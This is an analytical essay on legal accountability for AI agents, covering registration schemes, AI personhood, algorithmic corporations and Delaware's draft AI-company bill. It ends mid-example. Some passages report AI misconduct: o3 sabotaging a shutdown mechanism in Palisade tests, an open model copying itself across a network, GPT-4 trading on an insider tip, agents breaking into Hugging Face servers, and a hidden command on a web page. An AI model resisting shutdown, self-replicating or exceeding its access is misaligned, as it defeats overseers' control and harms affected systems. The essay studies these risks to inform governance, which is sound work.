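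*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a permanent Agent-ID for each AI agent and an Owner-ID for the human or organisation accountable for it. Every request would carry both. Hashes would link the records of the agent's acts, and a gap in the chain would count as evidence of forgery or omission. This design makes tracing easier than pairwise codes do, but it lets every supplier see the same owner. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and it has no official standing unless the organisation takes it further. The June 2026 version was set to expire on 3 December, since IETF drafts last at most six months.

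*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that even mature protocols can show that an AI agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was valid in law. A legislature can settle who is responsible by requiring somebody to accept responsibility before the agent starts work.

### Registration as a legal duty

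In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) draws on company registration to argue that if the law holds users or developers liable for what AI agents do, it should also require each agent to have a public link to the responsible human or business. A company has to file an address where others can deliver legal papers, so a supplier with a claim does not have to look for the shareholders. Private registers are not enough because they bind only their members, and someone whose computers are crashed by an agent may not be a member.

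Counterparties would do much of the enforcement. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee has the right to work, and a supplier could similarly face a penalty for dealing with an AI agent without checking its registration. The government would not have to find every unregistered AI agent itself. A foreign company would need to register its AI agents to do business in the country. Revoking a registration would also work as an "off-switch", because lawful businesses would stop dealing with the AI agent.

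That switch should work well against an AI agent that sells faulty goods, since every sale needs a buyer, but it would do little against one that floods an ordering system.

A register also needs rules on how long to keep records of bad behaviour. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an AI agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. Keeping records for a long time lets future trading partners punish misconduct. But economic models suggest that erasing some records can be better, partly because buyers otherwise concentrate on the few sellers with long, favourable histories. Owners might also sell AI agents with good records, giving the buyers reputations they did not earn.

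Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes using legal protection, rather than a government mandate, to get owners to register their AI agents. The proposal has three tiers. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a description of the agent and gives the owner legal protections. Limited liability is the incentive to join, and veil piercing, which removes that protection, is the sanction for abuse. According to Blycha and colleagues, the description covers the agent's function, responsible deployer, data access and degree of autonomy. Full registration also requires the owner to post a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee that can pay claims, and to adopt a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

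The bond matters because identification alone does little about companies that cannot pay. Let q be the chance that a victim can trace a loss to the trading company, and A the amount the owner can lose. The $10,000 precaution lowers the chance of the accident by four percentage points, so it is worth buying only if:

0.04 × q × A ≥ $10,000

If victims could always trace the loss, a $150,000 bond from the owner's savings would be enough, on top of the company's $100,000. If they could trace it only half the time, the bond would have to be $400,000.

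Offering limited liability as a reward for registering is risky. The trading company's owner already has this protection, so the offer would mainly attract people who trade without a company. If registration also capped the company's own liability at a bond smaller than its $100,000 in assets, victims would recover less than they do now.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed by Blycha and colleagues in November 2026, goes furthest. It would require everyone to register any AI agent that does something consequential, tie it to an identified legal person, and attach documents that set out its authority. Registration would ideally happen when the agent is created, because a later entry cannot show who authorised its earlier acts. Before each important act, each party's software would check the act against those documents and allow it, block it or pass it to a human. The supplier's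 software would stop the $30,000 order before a contract formed. Owners would also get a record of their rights in the AI system and its data, to use when selling or licensing them.

An independent registrar would keep the register, so that governments don't have to rely on what an AI company says about its own agents. The state could run the register or accredit a private one. Either way, the state would depend on Nooriam, the Australian company that developed the protocols, to specify, test and certify them.

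Registration under AULA would only partly constrain open-weight models that copy themselves. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. Such a copy would be unregistered, so participants in AULA would refuse to sell it computing power or pay it for work, but it could still break into other people's computers and use their processors. The protection also depends on how many businesses join, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the economic effects.

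### Existing laws and pending bills

The United States has no registration regime specifically for AI, according to Hadfield, while China has registers for algorithms and chatbots. Once its delayed rules apply, the European Union's AI Act will require providers of certain high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. The database will list products and providers, not each AI agent in use.

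The closest American bill is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. It would give consumers a right to use AI agents on large online platforms (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Providers of those agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, which could remove them for breaking duties of loyalty, care and security. The June draft set the threshold for a large platform at 50 million American customers or subscribers, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026).

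The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would burden small users because it counts people who run an AI agent only for themselves as providers, so they would have to register and keep real-time records like a large company. The FTC could let them register by declaring that they comply, which would keep the cost down but make false entries easier. The FTC or an approved certification body would have up to 180 days to evaluate each registration.

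Some AI agents could also avoid the register. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that act as the user by controlling the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Assistant does on Amazon. The bill also does not specify when an AI agent's purchase binds the user or who pays for an unauthorised purchase.

| Proposal | What the owner or provider must do | What it gets | Main means of enforcement |
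|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | Link the AI agent publicly to a responsible person | Access to lawful trade | Counterparties must check, and the state can revoke |
| Werbach | Obtain an identifier, and for higher tiers add a description and a bond | Legal protection from the second tier up | Veil piercing and claims on the bond |
| AULA | Register the AI agent with its responsible person and limits | Access to participants, and a record of rights | Software blocks unauthorised acts |
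| AI AGENT Act | Register with the FTC | Access to large platforms | Removal from the register and civil penalties |

Two members of the House of Representatives introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, describes standards that NIST would write to help organisations list the AI agents on their own systems and verify who built and operates them. The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and deploy AI agents, but the Act would not create a public register. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* reports the introduction of another House bill, which would make AI-powered web crawlers (programs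 that collect material from websites) disclose their identity and purpose. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### How earlier registers fared

The best experiment on identity checks concerns anonymous companies. Under international standards, firms that set up companies for clients should identify the real owner. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do by posing as would-be customers and sending more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in about 180 countries. They varied the emails at random. Some appeared to come from customers who posed a risk of corruption or terrorism, some mentioned the rules or the penalties, and some offered to pay extra for secrecy.

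In 48% of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules or penalties made no clear difference, but offering extra money made firms less likely to ask for certified documents. The experiment measured only replies to enquiries, so some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale.

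A developer or private registry that issues IDs would have the same conflict of interest, because it earns money from the customers it is supposed to check. This supports AULA's insistence on an independent registrar and suggests that regulators should send fake applicants to test whoever does the checking. Hadfield's plan to make counterparties check registrations does not solve this, because a supplier can confirm that an entry exists but not that the name on it is real. Britain ran a public register of the people who control companies for nearly a decade before compulsory identity checks began in November 2025.

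The American register of company owners had a different weakness, which was that the government dropped the reporting requirement for most companies soon after introducing it. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to tell the Treasury who really owned or controlled them. Reporting began in January 2024 and covered an estimated 32.6 million companies in the first year. The Treasury estimated that a first report would cost a company with a simple structure about $85. Well under half of the companies had reported by December 2024, when a Texas court blocked the requirement nationwide a few weeks before the main deadline. Higher courts lifted and restored the block over the following weeks. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report.

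The register barely operated, so the Act's history doesn't show whether it would have caught many criminals, but it does show that a duty on millions of small businesses can collapse before it produces benefits that anyone would defend. A register of AI agents would be especially hard to sustain if every copy needed a separate filing. At $85 per filing, registering forty sub-agents a day would cost the trading company $3,400 a day. The company could instead file once and let software issue linked identifiers to its sub-agents.

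Drones are a closer comparison, because the person responsible may be out of sight. American rules require most drones over 250 grams to broadcast an identifier, their position and the position of the operator or take-off point. Registration costs $5 for three years, and a recreational flyer can cover several drones with one registration. The public can receive the broadcast, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a name. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a hobbyist's claim that the rule was an unconstitutional search.

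The aviation regulator postponed enforcement by six months, until March 2024, partly because many owners could not get the equipment. Later that year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that police still had limited ability to use the signals. People can also forge the signals, using cheap hardware to broadcast the position of a drone that doesn't exist.

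Nobody can calculate the compliance rate from the broadcasts alone, because a receiver detects only the drones that transmit. Authorities need radar, cameras or witnesses to find the others. A register of AI agents would need a similar outside check, such as comparing its entries with a sample of automated traffic on shops' websites.

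## The case for and against giving AI agents legal status

A register can lead a victim to a human or a company, but a registered AI agent still has no assets or legal duties. Some scholars would give AI agents their own legal status, which need not include every right and duty a human has. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately for practical purposes, such as giving people who contract with an AI agent an entity they can sanction.

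American case law gives lawmakers little guidance on what legal status for AI agents should include. In *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, Banteka (2021) examined court decisions since 1809 and found that judges had recognised artificial entities as persons for varied reasons, which did not support personhood for AI systems. Banteka has since proposed a sliding scale of legal personhood instead of an all-or-nothing status, according to *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*.

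### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI agents "legal actors", with legal duties but not necessarily rights. The law would treat each agent's acts as its own. Lawmakers have more often granted protections with few duties, as they have for young children. The main precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which the paper mentions for completeness and rejects as a model.

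Some critics object that an AI agent is only a tool. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but that if a knife could perceive a coming murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to.

O'Keefe (2025) argues in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that giving AI agents legal duties would supply the wrongdoer that vicarious liability now lacks. If the trading company's AI agent had its own duty not to overload other people's computers, a court could treat the flood of requests as a tort. The company would then have to pay even if it had taken the $10,000 precaution.

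A court could get a similar result by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe expects this comparison to break down as AI agents do more things that no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once.

A legal actor with no property cannot pay a fine, so the proposal relies on developers to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a trained model's behaviour cannot be reduced to fixed rules, so developers cannot simply program it not to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on models' existing ability to read laws and reason about them with some reliability. They accept, however, that AI agents will not follow the law by default, and a model that understands a statute may still break it.

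### A fund for the AI agent's debts

Ugo Pagallo, a legal theorist, has suggested a digital version for robots of the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master could let a slave trade with. Slaves could not own property, so the fund legally remained the master's. A merchant whom the slave failed to pay could sue the master, normally for no more than the fund was worth, but for the full price if the master had ordered the deal.

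Suppose the trading company puts $20,000 into such a fund for its purchasing AI agent. A supplier that sells the agent $30,000 of paper on credit can collect only $20,000. The supplier can protect itself by checking the fund first and asking for the other $10,000 in advance.

A stranger cannot do that. Roman law also did not apply this cap to wrongs. If a slave injured someone, the master had to pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. The trading company would lose almost nothing by handing over an AI agent, because it could keep a copy. The fund is therefore a reasonable model for contracts but a poor one for accidents.

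A legislature could also let AI agents make contracts in their own names. Unless a fund backed those contracts, this would hurt suppliers, who would have a claim against software with no money instead of a company with $100,000.

### Electronic persons and companies without members

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm from robots. One was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Other options were compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and an electronic person would have needed something similar to pay for damage. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

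Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that software could already get much the same powers through a limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose owners are called members:

1. A human sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The human adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
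3. The human transfers money and other property to the company.
4. The human resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The law still does not recognise the program as a person, but the program controls a company that can own property, make contracts and sue. This arrangement is vulnerable because many state statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern suggested that two such companies could avoid this by owning each other.

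A victim could sue Bayern's company and collect whatever it owned, but the company would have no owner to pay any remaining damages and no human in charge of obeying a court order.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, run by AI agents. It would also own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name, but unlike Bayern's company, it would always have identifiable human owners. They would have to disclose their ownership when they formed the company, and a transfer of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

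The AI agent that manages an A-corp would hold a private key, a secret code for signing the company's acts, and could issue tokens with narrower powers to other AI agents. If the trading company's owner moved the purchasing into an A-corp, the manager could give a sub-agent a token to negotiate with one supplier and spend up to $20,000 before midnight. The supplier's software would check the token against a public registry, and a $30,000 order would fail because it exceeded the limit. The supplier would not need to know how many AI agents had taken part.

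Every act signed with a valid certificate would legally count as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. Acts signed without one would not count as the A-corp's, and neither would unsigned acts. This rule is sensible for contracts, because a supplier can refuse an unsigned order, but an AI agent can flood an ordering system without signing anything.

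Arbel and colleagues recognise that accident victims cannot check anyone's credentials beforehand. They would eventually require AI agents to take economically significant actions through A-corps, and would penalise businesses that dealt with agents without checking their credentials. An attacker can ignore this requirement, so courts would also need a rule for attributing unsigned acts.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners. They expect it to encourage people to use A-corps, and they argue that courts could still hold owners liable if they had been careless, ordered something illegal or abused the company form. They would accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary in practice. It may prove necessary, because in Zucca's model owners spread a business over many thinly funded entities.

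### The argument for A-corps

The argument has five premises:

1. The people who build and use AI agents cannot foresee or supervise everything the agents do.
2. AI agents respond to incentives, so a penalty that obstructs their goals can change their behaviour.
3. A penalty deters an AI agent only if it falls on the actor whose goals led to the harm.
4. AI agents need resources to achieve their goals, above all the computing power they run on.
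5. If A-corps hold those resources, the AI agents in charge will share control only with others whose goals fit theirs. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money.

Arbel and colleagues conclude that the surviving A-corps will behave as coherent actors, which courts can deter by taking their property. The AI agents would sort themselves into groups, so nobody would have to work out which copies and sub-agents belonged together.

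### What human liability can still do

Arbel and colleagues trace an AI agent's goals to its training data, two further kinds of training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment it works in. They compare the agent to a puppy that has learned not to urinate in the living room but thinks the bedroom is allowed. Even a careful owner may not discover the misunderstanding until it causes damage.

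One argument is that liability does not deter harm that a human could not practicably have prevented. But the human could still have decided not to use the AI agent. If a trading company could pay its damages, for example, strict liability would lead it to stop using an agent that costs more than it saves.

Human liability can also affect how AI agents behave. If deployers have to pay for accidents, they will pay more for a model that checks its own requests, which gives developers a reason to train one. Arbel and colleagues are right that nobody can supervise every act. But their argument also depends on some harms remaining under human liability that a threat against the AI agent could prevent more cheaply than better training or stricter limits.

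### Whether losing property deters an AI agent

Arbel and colleagues mean only that AI agents behave as if they weighed costs and benefits. They point out that even bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. AI agents already switch methods when a tool is slow or unavailable, but taking account of a lawsuit that may come two years later requires more than that.

There is little direct evidence that an AI agent in charge of real property would take more care because a court could seize that property, and neither of the following exercises shows this. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal incentives and see how language models respond. In a 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares in a simulated company and gave it an illegal inside tip. GPT-4 used the tip less often when they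 described a higher risk of getting caught, but it is now an old model, and the penalty was only a description in its instructions.

Suppose it would, and that the A-corp's manager cares only about keeping as much property as possible. An A-corp with $100,000 would skip the $10,000 precaution, just as the trading company's owner did. The judgment-proof problem may be even worse for A-corps, because a human owner might buy the precaution out of conscience.

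Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) introduces an essay by Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson on requiring AI agents to hold capital. The essay focuses on "untethered" agents, whose acts nobody can meaningfully trace to an accountable human or institution. Some have creators who died or who live beyond the reach of ordinary law, as in North Korea, and others belong to shell companies that cannot pay. A capital requirement would give such an agent something to lose. But regulators would have no one they could order to provide the money, so enforcement would depend on businesses refusing to deal with agents without capital.

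An A-corp's property also ultimately benefits its human owner. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that if the AI manager has goals the owner does not share, the owner can take the money out as dividends and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead let the manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

This weakens the case for deterring the AI agent directly. An owner who discovers that a manager has other goals will often prefer to switch models rather than pay it a salary. If the manager has no goals beyond the owner's, a fine works much as it does on an ordinary company, and the owner could respond by changing the manager's instructions.

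### Whether A-corps would become coherent actors

Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the need for a stable target. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may even confess to Betty's wrongs or hide their money with Betty. In that case, a court has to punish both.

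Some models' behaviour seems to depend on what would survive a shutdown. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that no other copy existed. Taking one copy's property may therefore have little effect on an AI agent whose other copies can finish the task. It would be simpler for the developer to retrain the model behind every copy, which doesn't require finding out which one caused the harm.

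AI agents clearly need computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that sell it to prefer A-corps as customers, because an A-corp can owe them money under an enforceable contract. They compare a stolen model without computing power to DNA in a test tube. But an AI agent can use computers without paying for them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate how AI agents would sort themselves into groups by imagining two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The first copy, which controls an A-corp, might let the second research car services to the airport but not buy a ticket, and give the second more powers as it proved reliable. An A-corp that gave both copies full control could waste its money on competing plans and fail.

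The same process occurs in human companies, which makes it plausible. But it favors A-corps that keep their money, whether or not they obey the law. Suppose an A-corp with $100,000 can gain $30,000 from a fraud that courts detect one time in five. Even if a court that detects the fraud takes everything the A-corp owns, including the gain, the A-corp makes an average profit of $4,000, so A-corps that commit this fraud could outgrow honest ones. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps that profit from trade would have their own reasons to stop rogue AI agents, and that the law could shut down offenders, though the second reply depends on catching them.

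### The humans behind every legal person

Shruti Rajagopalan, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argues that legal status is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding AI agents accountable. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), nonhuman legal persons have operated for 2,000 years through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. Rajagopalan's examples include Roman associations, modern corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf, an Islamic endowment. A Hindu idol can own land, but a human manages the land and can be removed for abusing the position. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two human guardians act for it.

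Rajagopalan applies five kinds of law to AI agents: agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. When nobody can identify the developer or deployer, all five fail because there is no responsible person to hold liable. Making the AI agent a legal person would allow it to be named as a defendant, but would not supply a representative, assets or a way to stop the agent.

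Rajagopalan would instead adapt the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and commercial trucking to AI agents. The adapted rules would cover registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout an agent's life, and suspension. Their purpose is to ensure that the chain of responsibility always ends with a human.

An A-corp would have assets and a known owner, so it avoids part of this criticism. But the owner need not know how the company is run. A court can make a human director explain a decision under oath, whereas an A-corp's owner could truthfully answer that the software had made it. Delaware requires corporate directors to be human, and a legislature could require the same of A-corps. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee, 2026) considers companies with AI managers and proposes that the owners keep the power to remove them. It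 also relies on the threat of liability to outsiders to make owners monitor the managers, which is harder to reconcile with limited liability.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that corporate personhood would give AI broad access to financial, economic and political systems. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway. They argue that registration, disclosed ownership and revocable credentials would make personhood a way to control them. This is a better argument for registration than for personhood, because a human or an ordinary company can be registered and hold the same credentials.

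### Liability shields and crime

*Of, For, and By the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) concluded that electronic persons would be too difficult to hold accountable when they violated other people's rights. For example, the people who profit from a robot could leave its victims to seek compensation from a legal person that has no money.

Governments have used a legal person in this way. The International Tin Council, which 22 countries and the European Economic Community had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court held in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts. The creditors eventually settled for a fraction of their claims. They were professional lenders and traders who had chosen to deal with the council, whereas someone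 whose computers are crashed by an AI agent has not chosen to deal with the agent.

Arbel and colleagues answer that limited liability still exposes owners to the loss of their stake, and that courts can pierce the corporate veil. But the trading company's owner could keep that stake very small, and courts seldom pierce the veil merely because a company is short of money. Their better answer is that people would remain liable for their own carelessness, so limited liability would mainly protect owners who had been careful.

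Gervais and Nay see no need to take the risk. They conclude that courts can achieve the practical purposes of legal personhood by attributing an AI agent's acts to the people behind it.

Lynn LoPucki, a corporate law scholar, accepted Bayern's argument that software could control companies, and concluded in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that this was a serious danger. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by humans. Unlike a human, a program that runs a criminal company does not risk prison. A company would also give the program a respectable name for opening accounts and hiring people who might not realise that software was in charge.

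LoPucki doubted that one government could prevent this. Countries compete for company registrations, companies can move between them easily, and officials often do not know who controls the companies they register. Arbel and colleagues think that a large country could force foreign A-corps to meet its standards by controlling access to its markets and computing power. Disclosed ownership would also make A-corps less attractive to criminals than the companies LoPucki feared. But the *Global Shell Games* experiment found that identity checks are often poor, so a named owner may be a stranger who took money to sign.

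### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have banned AI personhood, starting with Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's SB 837 had passed the legislature by 20 April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists it as the fourth ban to become law. But The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed a Tennessee bill as pending in late June, along with bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill, HB 3546, by 94 votes to 2 in March. Legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*.

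SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard, who filed a bill in Oklahoma, called AI a tool that should have no more rights than a hammer and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions. Most voters seem to agree that AI should be a tool. In a June 2026 poll cited in Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too*, 77% of registered voters wanted AI always to be a tool under human control.

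Laws in Idaho and Utah stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, which would rule out an electronic person. They may not rule out an A-corp, because the legal person would be a company with human owners. Tennessee and Wyoming already recognise decentralised organisations that make decisions through algorithms.

Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further and would bar AI from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. A ban on corporate office could keep an AI agent from managing an A-corp, and the rule on responsibility could conflict with O'Keefe and colleagues' plan to impose duties on AI agents. These bans would not stop a legislature from making the people behind AI agents strictly liable.

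### Whether status adds a defendant or replaces one

An A-corp could give a victim someone else to sue, or it could protect the company the victim would otherwise have sued. Suppose the trading company's owner moves its purchasing and $20,000 into an A-corp, leaving $80,000 in the trading company. The A-corp's AI agent then wrongfully causes a $1 million loss. The table shows how much the victim could collect, not counting the owner's savings.

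| Legal arrangement | If the trading company was careless | If the trading company was careful |
|---|---|---|
| No A-corp, negligence | $100,000 | Nothing |
| No A-corp, strict liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| A-corp liable, and the trading company liable for its own carelessness | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| A-corp liable, trading company protected | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| A-corp with compulsory insurance for the full loss | $1 million | $1 million |

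Arbel and colleagues want the arrangement in the third row. It improves on negligence because a court can hold the A-corp liable even when every human was careful. But holding the trading company strictly liable would also get the victim $100,000, without creating a new legal person. Compulsory insurance would not require a new legal person either, since the trading company could buy it.

Compensation is therefore a weak reason to create A-corps when a solvent human or company can be held liable. Deterrence would be a stronger reason if AI agents turned out to prevent harm because their A-corp's money was at risk. Researchers could test this by giving AI agents control of a budget, varying how much of it a penalty could take, and measuring how often they caused harm that nobody had told them to avoid.

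An A-corp must have an owner, so it would not cover an AI agent that nobody owns, although legal status might seem more useful for such an agent. Blycha and colleagues would let an agent's authority lapse if it lost contact with its principal, and would refuse to register one that acted on its own behalf. They leave open whether the law should ever recognise such an agent as a person.

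## The Delaware and Argentine bills for AI-run companies

Delaware and Argentina have each drafted a bill for companies run by AI agents. Delaware's draft, dated 2 June 2026, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Argentina's bill on "automated companies" is dated 29 May 2026. Under both bills, as with an A-corp, the company would own the property and owe the debts while software made the decisions.

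Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is an example of what such software might do. An AI agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set prices and hired employees there since April 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

### Where the Delaware draft stands

Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, whose taxes and fees supply about a third of the state's revenue. In its annual report, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) described plans for a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which companies test something new under supervision while the state lifts some of its rules. These plans led to a 36-page draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The local news site Spotlight Delaware reported that the bill's principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer.

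Nobody had introduced the Delaware bill by 19 November 2026, when Quinn still linked to the June text. A legislator on the subcommittee that produced the draft expects the General Assembly to consider it in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it to pass.

### Admission to the sandbox

Each AIC has exactly one owner, called its member. The draft's company rules would let an individual be the member, but the sandbox rules admit only companies and other entities organised in Delaware. The trading company could therefore apply if it were a Delaware company, but its human owner could not. One AIC cannot own another, which rules out Bayern's idea of two companies that own each other.

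A committee with ten voting members decides which applicants to admit. The Secretary of State chairs it and appoints two other members. The remaining members are the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, and two lawyers and two AI specialists whom the governor appoints. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and applicants cannot appeal.

Applicants have to describe the risks to outsiders, explain how they would stop the AI agent in an emergency, and swear that they can terminate it. They can ask for exemptions from particular state laws, but the committee can grant them only if the responsible agency agrees. Criminal and consumer protection laws still apply.

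The sandbox would run for 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Some duties would last longer. For example, a company would have to keep its records for two years after leaving the sandbox. The draft has no rule on what happens to this duty when the Act expires, although general Delaware law might preserve it.

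An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity that deals with it. The definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC buy paper from a supplier but not sell groceries to a shopper, so a shop like Andon Market would not qualify. Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, that the state does not endorse the test, and when the test will end. It does not have to disclose this to other people it might harm, such as a stranger whose computers it crashes.

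### The AI agent as manager

The AI agent manages the AIC's affairs, and section 81-301 makes it "an agent of the AIC". This reverses the Restatement's position, so a supplier could rely on the ordinary rules of actual and apparent authority instead of asking a court to apply them by analogy. The legal person is the AIC, not the software, so a supplier with a claim would sue the AIC.

The draft does not mention copies or sub-agents. It defines the manager as "the AI agent" the member has designated, so if the manager starts sub-agents, a court would have to decide whether they are part of the manager or tools it uses. Either way, their acts would probably count as the AIC's own.

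Section 81-103 addresses software's state of mind with two presumptions. The first is that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the AI agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". In *Quoine*, the judges had to reconstruct what a programmer had been thinking years earlier. Under the presumption, if an AIC bought paper at a hundredth of the normal price, a court could presume that it knew the price was a mistake, because the model could have derived that. The presumption may be too broad, because a language model can derive an enormous number of facts from its training, including the contents of patents and regulations that it never consulted for the task.

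The second presumption is that the AI agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If an AIC's manager crashed another firm's ordering system, the firm could sue the AIC for trespass to chattels without finding a human who intended the crash. Ayres and Balkin proposed much the same rule.

### Records

The manager must document every action in a signed record, and the member must do the same for its own actions. Under the sandbox rules, a record includes everything the AI agent receives as input or creates as output. That covers the web pages it reads, so an investigator could check whether a hidden command on a supplier's site started the flood. The Secretary of State, who administers the sandbox, can inspect the records on request.

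The AIC keeps its own log, though, and the draft does not require it to deposit copies or hashes with an outsider. The public also cannot use Delaware's freedom of information law to see what companies submit to the sandbox's administrators. A victim who sues could still ask a court to order the AIC to hand over its records.

The public certificate that creates the AIC includes its member's name, but finding a human behind the company may be harder, because the member can be a limited liability company and Delaware does not publish the owners of those. The AIC must also give the name of a human representative to its registered agent, the local firm that receives legal papers on its behalf.

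### Capital and the member's shield

Under section 81-102, an AIC is "adequately capitalized" only if it passes all five of these tests:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has sufficient capital for its business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, by more than a minimum amount.
- It holds at least that minimum amount in cash or investments that it can quickly turn into cash.

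The draft doesn't specify the minimum or a formula for calculating it. It leaves the amount to the Secretary of State, who could set it at $5,000 or $5 million.

The member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm occurred, section 81-303 also protects the member from arguments that the AIC was just its instrument or that agency law makes it responsible for the AIC's acts. The member is still liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Under section 81-302, the member also remains liable for its own conduct, so a trading company that carelessly skipped the $10,000 precaution could still face a negligence claim.

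The member must also add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", a duty that the AIC's creditors can enforce and that could undo much of this protection.

### The $1 million loss under the draft

Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum at $25,000. The trading company becomes the member of an AIC, moves $40,000 into it and keeps its other $60,000. The AIC has no debts. The trading company itself is careful, but the AIC's AI agent then crashes another firm's ordering system, and a court orders the AIC to pay $1 million.

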